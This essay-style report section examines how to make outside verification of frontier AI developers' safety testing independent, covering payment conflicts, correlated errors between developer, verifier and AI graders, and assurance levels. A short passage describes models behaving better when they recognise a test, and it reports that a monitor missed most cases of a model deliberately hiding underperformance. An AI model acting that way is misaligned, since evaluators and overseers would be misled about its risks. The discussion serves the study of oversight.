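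Tirole thought hidden rewards would usually take some form other than money. An AI developer could, for example, reward a verifier with early access to its next model, free computing or a job for one of the verifier's staff. Tirole also thought long relationships made hidden rewards easier to arrange, which is a reason to rotate verifiers, although Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports on its own. His theory explains how such rewards could make verification worthless, but does not show how often this happens.

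### Bias without dishonesty

A verifier that sincerely believes its favourable report isn't weighing B against q(F + L), so raising the penalty may do little to change its mind. *The impossibility of auditor independence*, a 1997 paper by Bazerman and two colleagues, argued that company auditors are normally in this position. It said that auditors come to see the managers who hire and pay them as clients and favour them without intending to, and it concluded that impartiality was psychologically impossible under those arrangements. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* called this conclusion extreme.

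The experimental evidence suggests that who hires an auditor has a milder effect. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The company-hired auditors' own valuations were also more favourable, but the difference was not statistically significant.

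The line about who had hired the auditors made a difference even though nobody in this experiment had a real client or any money at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

Moore and colleagues then tested whether people knew they were biased. They had members of the public act as advisers to the buyer or seller of a company and give a public valuation. Each adviser then gave the experimenters a private valuation and could earn extra money if it came close to the experts' valuation. The private valuations still favoured the adviser's own side, which suggests the advisers believed what they had said in public.

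The Gujarat results are evidence against the strong claim, since auditors there reported much more truthfully once their incentives changed. But those auditors were reporting pollution readings, which a second person can measure. Re-checks and fines should also work fairly well for claims about which tests ran, and on which build. Bias is harder to remove from judgments with no agreed answer, such as whether testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities or whether a developer has resolved a serious finding, so it matters more who hires the verifier for these.

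### The 737 MAX

At Boeing, the verifiers were the company's own employees. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, has long let manufacturers' staff check some aircraft designs on its behalf, because it can't employ enough engineers to check everything. Under the arrangement Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected these employees, who reported to its managers.

New software on the 737 MAX, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A September 2020 report by the US House transport committee described a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the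 FAA agreed. The report also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees with this authority who replied perceived undue pressure.

For such an employee, B includes a salary, promotion and colleagues' goodwill. The case is weaker evidence that the regulator's own staff would have caught the problem, because Boeing withheld information from the FAA and the committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in the company's favour. Congress kept the delegation system, but in December 2020 it passed a law that gave the FAA more control over who represents it and set penalties for managers who interfere with those representatives.

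An AI developer's internal auditor is in much the same position as Boeing's representatives, so outsiders should not treat the auditor's signature as independent confirmation.

### What AI evaluators depend on

Most outside evaluators of AI models need something from the developers. Brundage and colleagues report that these organisations generally rely on philanthropy and on payments from AI companies. They estimate that the field of dedicated safety evaluation employs only a few hundred people full-time.

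METR is one of the larger non-profits, with roughly 21 to 50 staff. It stated on its website in 2025 that it had not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some had given it free access to models and computing credits. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the credits are still worth money, and METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

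Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, has about 15 to 20 staff. An organisation that small may depend heavily on a single developer even if it charges nothing, because losing access to one company's models could end a line of research. A fee would add to this dependence. Anyone relying on an evaluation therefore needs to know what the developer paid or provided for it, as well as how the evaluator funds its work overall.

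AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, campaigns for audits and works on standards for them but does not carry them out. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years at OpenAI. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a $13 million target, which would pay for 14 staff for two years. Its donors include charities, the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks and writes its own standards, and current and former employees of leading developers. Brundage said the employees "would love to see more accountability". AVERI described them as non-executive, but many of them presumably own shares in the companies they work for.

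Supporters of auditing can have interests of their own. Fathom, another of AVERI's donors, campaigns for a licensing system for independent verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, co-wrote the article on Anthropic's break-ins to promote a bill that would create such a system. Brundage and colleagues include staff from METR, Apollo and the commercial testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work if developers had to hire auditors. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but their supporters should face the same test of appearance as a verifier.

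Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so neither needs a developer's fee. The UK institute has reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The US center has much less. But public funding doesn't by itself give government institutes access to a company's systems, and a developer that provides early access voluntarily can also delay it, shorten it or attach conditions.

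This dependence on access may matter more than fees. Brundage and colleagues describe developers as taking part voluntarily, negotiating separate confidential contracts and having a good deal of influence over the terms. An evaluator may soften its conclusions to avoid losing access to the next model, even if the developer never asks it to. The paper's contributors include evaluators, so it partly describes their own working conditions, though this does not prove that any of them has softened a report.

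The prospect of a job at an AI company creates a similar pressure. According to Kahn, the few people with the right mix of technical and governance skills often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction, along with public disclosure of financial ties. Illinois has also adopted conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. Long waiting periods could make this small field even smaller, because specialists who can't go back to industry may decide not to become verifiers.

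### Four ways to appoint a verifier

Developers and governments have four main options, which differ in who can reward or dismiss the verifier.

| Arrangement | Effect on the verifier's incentives | Speed and access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management hires | Managers control the fee and the next contract | Fast, with access by contract | Managers can shop for leniency |
| An independent board committee hires | Managers have less control, but the company still pays | Fairly fast, with directors' backing | Directors may share managers' interest in the launch |
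| An outside body assigns from a levy-funded pool | Leniency does not win the next assignment | Slower unless the body assigns early | Few qualified verifiers, who may still want favours |
| Government staff check | No fee or contract is at stake | Depends on legal powers and staffing | Political pressure, vacancies and job offers |

Six developers have committed under a White House accord to use outside auditors, and the easiest way to meet that commitment is for management to hire the verifier, which it can do within weeks. This arrangement is also the closest to the old system in Gujarat. If Example AI's head of safety signs the attestation and chooses who checks it, the verifier has a commercial reason not to find a missing test. A contract can reduce this problem by fixing the fee in advance, running for several years and requiring the developer to publish its reasons if it ends the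 work early.

Having a board committee choose the verifier would be a modest change with a precedent in auditing. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board to appoint the outside auditor and set its fee. Committee members must be independent of management, but they may own shares, which could lose value if a launch is delayed. The committee also needs someone who can judge a verifier's competence in AI testing, or it will probably accept whomever managers suggest. In a version of this arrangement, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has a say in choosing the outside reviewer of a Risk Report.

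A levy-funded pool comes closest to the reform that worked in Gujarat. Its administrators would assign a verifier to each developer and pay the verifier a flat fee, and a second verifier would re-check a random share of the work. If six developers each released four major models a year and each check cost $2 million, the pool would need $48 million a year, less than the UK institute's budget.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose $1.5 million of the verifier's $2 million gain from pleasing the client came from the hope of another contract, and the other $500,000 came from goodwill, such as credits and job prospects. If the pool assigned verifiers, the $1.5 million would disappear. The expected cost of lying would then equal the remaining gain, even with a 5% chance of discovery.

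A pool of only four or five qualified verifiers would protect independence less well, because each verifier would expect to meet the same developers repeatedly, and the developers could remember who had been helpful. Some verifiers would also have to step aside because they had advised the developer or helped design its tests. The pool would work better if part of the levy were spent on training new verifiers.

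Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, and by large customers. They say there is little evidence on how well any of these alternatives works and recommend more research rather than a particular model. An insurer's interests match the public's only for harms it would have to pay for, so it might care little about a missing test for a risk its policy excludes.

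Government staff depend least on the developer's money, but India's experience shows the risk of relying on them alone. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at the state pollution control boards were vacant in 2025, which is one reason the government turned to outside auditors. Public bodies can also have financial conflicts of interest. Permit fees from the industries they regulate are the largest source of revenue for several of the boards. An AI institute that charged developers for each approval could have a similar interest in granting approvals.

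### Should developers pay?

People who favor letting developers hire and pay their own auditors usually argue first that it is faster. A developer that finishes training in February and wants to launch in March can't wait for a public body to find a verifier. Managers also know which firms have the necessary skills, and can give them confidential access under an ordinary contract. Companies have hired their own financial auditors for generations, and investors still rely on the results.

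Speed is the easiest part to answer. A pool could assign each developer a verifier for two or three years, before anyone knew which models the developer would release. The verifier could learn the company's systems in advance and start work as soon as the test plan was fixed. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial audit, because auditors need time to learn the client's books. Tirole's point about long relationships is a reason to end the assignment after a fixed term and have someone else re-check part of the work.

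The argument about expertise is stronger. A random draw is useless if it assigns a cybersecurity specialist to judge a virology test. Whoever runs the pool would have to draw from people qualified in each subject or assemble a team, and some subjects might have only two candidates. A developer could reasonably object to a verifier who lacked the skills or had a conflict of interest, as long as someone else ruled on the objection. Access depends more on legal powers and security than on payment. A law or licence could require developers to give an assigned verifier access on the same confidential terms as one they had hired.

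Financial audit is a less reassuring precedent than it first appears. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. EY missed the fraud at Wirecard despite having many reasons to be careful. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

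Financial audits can be valuable even though clients pay for them, and most do not end in scandal. But company auditors have protections that AI verifiers mostly lack. The law requires a listed company to have an auditor, but lets it change auditors. The PCAOB inspects auditors' work, and investors can sue auditors. A developer that uses verifiers voluntarily can respond to a strict one by hiring none next time, so an AI verifier has more to lose than an auditor by being strict.

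Freedman and Hadfield support licensing verifiers, which would bring AI closer to financial audit because a verifier could lose its licence. But if developers could choose freely among licensed verifiers, the verifiers might compete to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did even though they needed certification. The licensing body would have to re-check verifiers' work often enough to make leniency unprofitable.

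Who controls the money probably matters more than who supplies it. A developer can pay a fixed levy into a pool without choosing the verifier, setting the fee or deciding whether to renew the contract, much as Gujarat's plants now do. Until such a pool exists, having a board committee hire the verifier on a fixed-term contract is the better of the two arrangements a developer can set up by itself. It would be better still if the developer published the fee, any credits and the terms of access, and let a government institute re-check a random sample of the verifier's work.

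## Shared information and shared mistakes

Suppose a levy-funded pool assigns Example AI a verifier who has no stake in the launch. Example AI's staff have misconfigured a jailbreak test, so the software cuts off every answer after 200 words, before the model reaches anything dangerous. They send the verifier 50 transcripts, tell her that the safeguards held in all of them, and lend her the test software. She reads the 50 harmless answers, runs the software, gets the same score as the staff did, and signs off on the test.

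She was honest, but she had only the evidence that staff chose, knew what answer to expect, and used their method. Any one of these can make a verifier repeat a developer's mistake. Changing who pays the verifier does not give it independence of information, which is the ability to obtain evidence and reach a view without relying on what the developer selects or suggests.

### The arithmetic of a second check

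If a developer and a verifier each have a chance p of overlooking a given gap in the developer's testing, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is p × p. When p is 0.1, that is 1%.

Usually their errors are related, because whatever hid the gap from the developer may hide it from the verifier too. The correlation between their errors, written ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the verifier misses exactly the gaps that the developer missed. Once the developer has missed a gap, the chance that the verifier misses it as well is p + ρ(1 − p). Multiplying this by p gives the chance that both miss it:

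p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the developer and the verifier would both miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, of gaps. Out of 1,000 gaps, the developer would overlook 100. The verifier would find 90 of those if its errors were unrelated to the developer's, but 45 if the correlation were 0.5.

Correlation between the two parties' mistakes matters more when both are good at their jobs. If each misses only 1% of gaps and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 0.01%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they miss about 0.5%, which is 50 times as many.

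Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have the same problem when one operator checks another's work. Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) proposes five levels of dependence between two human actions, each with an equation for the chance that the second action fails after the first has failed. In the equations, k is the chance that the second action would fail if the two were independent. The table applies the equations to a developer and a verifier who each miss 10% of gaps.

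| Dependence | Equation | Verifier misses a gap the developer missed | Both miss a given gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 2.29% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

When both parties miss gaps at the same rate, the levels correspond to correlations of 0, 0.05, 0.143, 0.5 and 1.

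Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to choose a level of dependence by considering how close together the two actions are in time and place, and how similar the people are in training, status and responsibility. In their tax return example, if someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same order, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes the dependence low, though a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. Waiting a day helps with arithmetic, but not much with an ambiguous instruction, which the person will probably misread the same way again.

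Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the percentages behind the equations had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades even though the handbook recommended revising them. They estimated dependence from the errors of students starting up a simulated reactor, and their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate came from 12 to 16 trials, and in every pair at least one student had failed both actions, so these pairs may be more dependent than most. The experiment also covered successive steps by one operator rather than one person checking another.

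A precise value of ρ for an AI developer and its verifier therefore deserves little trust. The formula is more useful for comparing arrangements and for showing how much a claim of "two independent checks" depends on the checks actually being independent.

### Twenty-seven programs

Programmers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions do fail independently.

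Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it could enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared their answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

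Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If they had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so the shared failures did not come from classmates copying each other. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California also failed on all 323 of those inputs. If the two programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would be expected to fail together less than once. Their failures had a correlation of about 0.59, though they were an extreme pair.

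About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic rather than the specification.

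The experiment covered one problem, and the programs were at most 1,004 lines long. Most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of the technique criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. They had concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that extra versions were useless. Many faults appeared in only one program, and a second version could have exposed those.

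The most likely explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder than others. Suppose 90% of gaps are easy to find, and a competent person misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and the same person misses 82% of those. On average, this person misses 10% of all gaps. Two such people who have never met will miss the same 6.8% of gaps, rather than the 1% expected if their mistakes were independent, because almost all the gaps they both miss are hard ones. Adding a third person lowers the share that everyone misses only to 5.5%.

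Adding verifiers with the same training is therefore an inefficient way to find the gaps that are hard to spot. Adding a verifier who finds different things hard would help more. For example, if two machine-learning engineers have approved a biology test, the third reviewer should probably be a virologist.

### Double-checks in hospitals

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says something like "This is 5 ml of paracetamol, can you check it?" The second nurse then expects 5 ml and may misread a syringe that holds 6 ml.

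For 22 weeks in 2016, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing, so many errors were minor.

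Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses and explained at length, with a flow chart, how to do one. Nurses did independent checks for only 36 doses (1%), primed checks for 3,296 (92.5%), and incomplete checks or none for the remaining 231.

Double-checked doses had 72 errors per 100, and the others had 71. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the checks may have had no effect. An average check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which cost about A$2.7 million a year across the hospital.

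Checks that nurses chose to make seem to have worked better. Policy did not require a double-check for another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs, but nurses asked for one on 416 of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for those 416 doses than for the rest, although only seven of the checks were independent. So primed checks are not always worthless. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure may get more careful attention than one who is following a rule. But the nurses decided when to ask, so something else about those occasions may explain the difference.

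The study could not show whether independent checks work, because nurses made so few of them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, an earlier review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), found 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no significant link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. No study measured harm to patients, and only three of the 13 explained whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

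Some of the studies were poorly designed to test double-checking. One had nurses report their own errors in the double-checked group but searched medical records for errors in the other group, which would make double-checking look better than it was. A well-run simulation planted a wrong dose for 43 pairs of nurses to find. A third of the pairs in the double-checking group noticed it, compared with 9% in the single-checking group. The difference is large, but it may not be real because the groups were small and handled different drugs.

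Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, not that double-checks fail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that hospitals should continue to use independent checks selectively. Both positions are reasonable. The clearest lesson for AI is that a required independent check can easily stop being independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later systematic review, notes that a record of a completed check doesn't show that the check was independent. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses don't follow the rules. A verifier with four days left before a launch will feel similar pressure to accept a helpful summary.

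### Shared tests and limited access

Verifiers often use the same public benchmarks and test software as the developer. This makes their scores easy to compare, but any fault in the software affects both sets of scores. An outsider who reran GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench evaluations with OpenAI's original, faulty configuration would probably have got the same wrong scores and reported that they matched OpenAI's.

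The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmation, in which assessors examine the developer's own evaluations, from robustness assessments, in which they choose their own methods. Confirmation is better for checking whether staff did what they reported, but an assessor who uses a different method is more likely to notice a flaw in the original test. Anyone who reused the files from OpenAI's retired protein test would have kept the hint hidden in a variable name, while a biologist who wrote a new test might have got a noticeably lower score and asked why.

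In the opening example, a reviewer could not have found the error by reading the test plan, because the plan would have called for full answers. The reviewer would have had to look at the raw output or run a separate test to learn that the software was cutting the answers short.

Access can also be too narrow. If a verifier can only send prompts and read the answers, it may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. It also has to trust the developer about which version is answering and whether the settings match those that users will get. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Still, a verifier querying the public product can choose the questions and see what an ordinary user would see, which it can't do by reading selected transcripts.

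### Graders that make the same errors

Developers use AI models to grade many of their tests, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is B, but the tested model and the grader both arrive at C. The grader will mark C as correct. If the verifier checks the grades with a similar model, that model may make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, each model used as a grader inflated the scores of less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that it shared with them. The inflation was especially large for models from the grader's own provider or family. Models more accurate than the grader received scores that were too low.

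In safety testing, the effect of such errors depends on what the test measures. Inflated marks on a test of dangerous knowledge make the model look more dangerous than it is, which may delay a release but is unlikely to hide a risk. On a test of safeguards, the grader has to recognise harmful answers. If the grader and the model both fail to recognise why a chemical recipe is dangerous, the grader will mark the answer as safe, and the developer will overestimate how well its safeguards work.

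Switching to another company's model may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared general language models with specialised "decision models" at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of grader made correlated errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's more expensive version. A second decision model, from another vendor and with a different underlying model, showed a similar pattern. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

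The vendor of one decision model had warned that it might take negations and limits in the criteria too literally. The researchers told the language models to watch for both, but the language models still repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. Shared training, unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, or a reluctance among the graders to give top marks may have contributed. The data could not separate these causes, and two decision models are too few to represent all decision models.

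Some comparisons find no sign that a grader favours answers from its own model family. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) used a DeepSeek model to grade answers, some of them from another DeepSeek model. To check for bias, the researchers compared its scores with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The DeepSeek grader's scores were about 0.12 points higher, and the gap was much the same whichever family had written the answer. Four graders from three companies also scored the same 41 answers, and their scores correlated at between 0.79 and 0.91. The researchers took this as a sign of consistency, but graders that shared some of the same errors would also agree, so agreement alone can't show that they are right.

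The practical remedy in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* is to compare each grader with known correct answers, separately for every model it grades. In safety testing, this usually means having experts mark a random sample by hand without seeing the grader's marks. At ten minutes each, 300 answers would take an expert 50 hours, which is a real but modest amount of time if the release decision depends on the score.

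### Models that recognise a test

The developer and the verifier could also make the same mistake if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Many safety tests look artificial. They may use invented company names or an unlocked file of passwords, or end as soon as the model makes one choice. If a model responds to these signs by acting cautiously, the developer will get a reassuring result, and so will a verifier whose tests look similar, even if its staff wrote every question themselves.

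In the formula, ρ would then be close to 1 for any risk that appears only when the model does not detect testing, so clean results from ten verifiers would provide little more information than a clean result from one.

Such behaviour could be hard to detect, since OpenAI's monitor missed most cases where Astra hid its deliberate underperformance. Astra was following an instruction, so this isn't evidence that it recognises tests and changes its behaviour on its own. But a verifier can't assume that a model would mention its suspicions in its reasoning.

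Verifiers can reduce the risk by making their tests as realistic and as different from each other as possible. One verifier might build a test from records of the developer's own staff using the model, with their consent and with private details removed. Another could compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use after a limited launch. Both approaches need more access than a verifier usually has, and the second produces evidence only once some people are using the model. Brundage and colleagues include realistic tests and protection against gaming in their requirements for a rigorous audit, but realistic tests can be more dangerous to run. For example, testing a model on a fake bank with an obviously fake website is safer than testing it on one connected to live systems.

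### How much should the verifier know?

Like in-house testers, a verifier needs the engineers' advice on prompts and tools, and on which odd results are just software faults. Telling the verifier nothing would keep its errors separate from the developer's, but it would then test the model badly.

The Frontier Model Forum advises assessors to review methods early, when developers can still improve them. It also says that reviews of a developer's whole safety argument work best with repeated feedback between reviewer and developer. This is sensible advice for improving the tests, but following it makes the verifier less independent. A reviewer who suggested changes to a test, and saw the developer adopt most of them, may find it hard to say later that the test was misconceived. After many meetings with the developer's staff, a reviewer may also have come to share their view of which risks are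 realistic.

The formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the developer and a well-briefed verifier each miss 10% of gaps, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Together they miss 5.5%. A verifier that works alone and knows less might miss 40%, but if its errors are unrelated to the developer's, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, which is slightly better. The less informed verifier could miss up to 55% of gaps before this result became worse than the well-briefed verifier's.

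But if the briefing creates a correlation of only 0.2, the well-briefed verifier and the developer together miss 2.8%, and the ignorant verifier is the worse choice. Complete ignorance also doesn't guarantee unrelated errors, as the 27 programs showed. It is best to give the verifier technical knowledge but, at least at first, not the developer's conclusions. Example AI's engineers can explain how to connect the model to a web browser without mentioning that it scored 0.58 or that they consider that score safe.

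### Judging first and comparing later

A verifier can get most of the benefit of both independence and knowledge by forming its own judgement before seeing the developer's results. At Example AI, before opening the test plan, the verifier would read the safety framework and a technical description of the model, then write down which risks the plan should cover and which tests are critical. For tests that need human judgement, it would mark transcripts without seeing the developer's marks.

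The Sydney hospital case shows that a written rule is not enough to keep this step independent. An outside registry could hold the developer's scores and conclusions and release them only when the verifier has filed its own. This slows the verifier, which will have to rediscover some things that the developer could have explained in five minutes. It also works only once for each set of results, and not at all if the developer has already announced them. A large developer may need to keep part of the verifier's team away from its staff until the verifier has filed its first judgement.

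The verifier should also choose its own samples and design some of its own tests. A random sample from the complete set of transcripts could have included ones that Example AI left out of its 50. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can also borrow methods from fields such as cybersecurity and safety engineering, which may reveal failures that ordinary AI evaluations don't test for.

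Independent tests are the most expensive remedy. A biology test may need weeks of a specialist's time, secure computers and a version of the model without safeguards. The results can also be hard to compare with the developer's, because the field has few technical standards. If Example AI reports a score of 0.58 on its test and the verifier gets 0.71 on a different one, the difference may come from the questions. A verifier with a limited budget should run its own tests for the few risks where a shared error would do the most harm, and use the developer's tests for the rest.

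Before running any test, the verifier and the developer should each record what they expect and what result would change their minds. Suppose the verifier predicts that the model will solve between 45 and 60 of 100 hacking tasks, but the model solves only 12. The verifier should check for a broken tool before accepting that the model is weak. Without the prediction, the verifier might find 12 plausible, especially if the developer had also reported a low score. The record also makes it harder for the developer to dismiss a score of 80 by calling the test unrealistic afterwards.

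Predictions take only an hour or two to write, but they are often wrong, and a developer may not want a record showing that its own staff expected a dangerous result. Each side also has to keep its predictions sealed until both have filed, or the first set will influence the second.

The developer and the verifier should exchange findings only after each has finished its own review. Suppose Example AI's graders marked 6 of 200 jailbreak transcripts as harmful, and the verifier, without seeing those marks, found the same 6 and another 8. Example AI then shows that 5 of the 8 contain only information from school textbooks. The verifier accepts this but stands by the other 3, which brings the total to 9. If the verifier had seen the developer's marks first, it might have confirmed the 6 and skimmed the rest.

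Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. As a simple safeguard, the verifier can keep its first judgement unchanged on file and record every later revision with its reason. It would have good reason to change a finding if the developer showed that the browser had crashed, but not if the developer merely considered the reading too strict. The exchange may add days of argument shortly before a launch. The verifier could also still give in on a point where it was right, though a later reviewer could find that point by comparing the first judgement with the final one.

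## What outside reviews of AI developers have confirmed

Reviewers can truthfully say they "independently reviewed" the testing whether they submitted their own judgement before seeing the developer's results or only read the developer's summary over a weekend. Accountants dealt with this problem by defining separate kinds of engagement, each with its own wording for the conclusion, so that readers can tell roughly how much work was done.

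### Three forms of words

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant and the client agree on a list of checks in advance. The accountant performs the checks and reports the results without giving an opinion. For Example AI, the report might read, "We looked in the job logs for each of the 40 tests in plan P-3. We found completed jobs for 39 of them and none for test 27." Readers have to decide whether test 27 matters and whether these were the right checks.

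In a limited assurance engagement, the accountant reaches a conclusion from fairly light work, mostly asking staff questions and making comparisons that might expose something odd. The accountant words the conclusion negatively, writing that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the company's statement is materially wrong. Someone who looked at very little could write the same sentence, so the accountant must also summarise the work in the report.

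Reasonable assurance is the level of assurance an ordinary annual audit provides. The accountant tests the records until the risk of a wrong conclusion is low, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, Example AI ran the tests in plan P-3, in all material respects, before 6 March." The assurance is high but not absolute, because auditors work from samples and a good forgery can fool them. An AI verifier who used this wording would also have to say which missing tests count as material.

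Agreed-upon procedures may be more useful than they sound for checking a claim that testing is complete. Whether a log exists for test 27 is a factual question, so readers can use the answer without relying on anyone's view of the risk. A reviewer's opinion is more useful for claims that require judgement, such as the claim that the developer resolved every serious finding.

### What a favourable review is worth

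Suppose that 90% of developers' claims are true, and that a verifier confirms every true claim and catches a share s of the false ones. A claim that the verifier has confirmed is then true with probability:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1(1 − s))

If 90% of claims are true, 100 out of 1,000 are false. A weak verifier that catches a fifth of false claims (s = 0.2) would confirm 80 of those 100, and a thorough one that catches nine-tenths (s = 0.9) would confirm 10. A claim confirmed by the weak verifier is 92% likely to be true, about two percentage points more than without any review. For the thorough verifier, the figure is 99%.

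A verifier who is short of time or documents may fail to confirm some true claims, so the assumption that verifiers confirm all of them is generous. If the thorough verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, its confirmations are almost as reliable as before, but its rejections become hard to interpret because it would reject 90 true claims along with 90 false ones. Developers therefore have a fair reason to want a chance to reply to a rejection.

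The starting figure matters more. If only half of the claims were true, the weak verifier's confirmation would raise the probability to 56%, and the thorough verifier's to 91%. Nobody has measured the starting figure or s, the share of false claims a verifier catches, for AI developers. A published review that corrects a claim shows that s is above zero, but not how many false claims the reviewers missed.

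### Checking the tests or helping to run them

According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test robustness with their own methods, or supplement what the developer did. When confirming the work, they can also check how the developer reasoned from its results to its conclusion about safety, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. When testing robustness, they can attack the safeguards.

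In supplementation, an outside body designs or runs a test for a developer that lacks a specialist or has too few people during a busy period. SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI are probably an example. Such tests may be excellent, but they are part of the developer's testing, so someone else would still have to check that the developer reported them correctly.

The Forum suggests that confirming selected points may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, and that a model close to one might also need a robustness assessment. This is sensible for judging risk, but it works less well for checking whether testing is complete, because the belief that a model is far from a threshold depends on the tests being checked.

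### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues classify audits into four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence the audits justify. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, with its reasoning and with filters on or off; written statements; key staff | Three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
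| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of test logs; computing and decision records; staff in several departments | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
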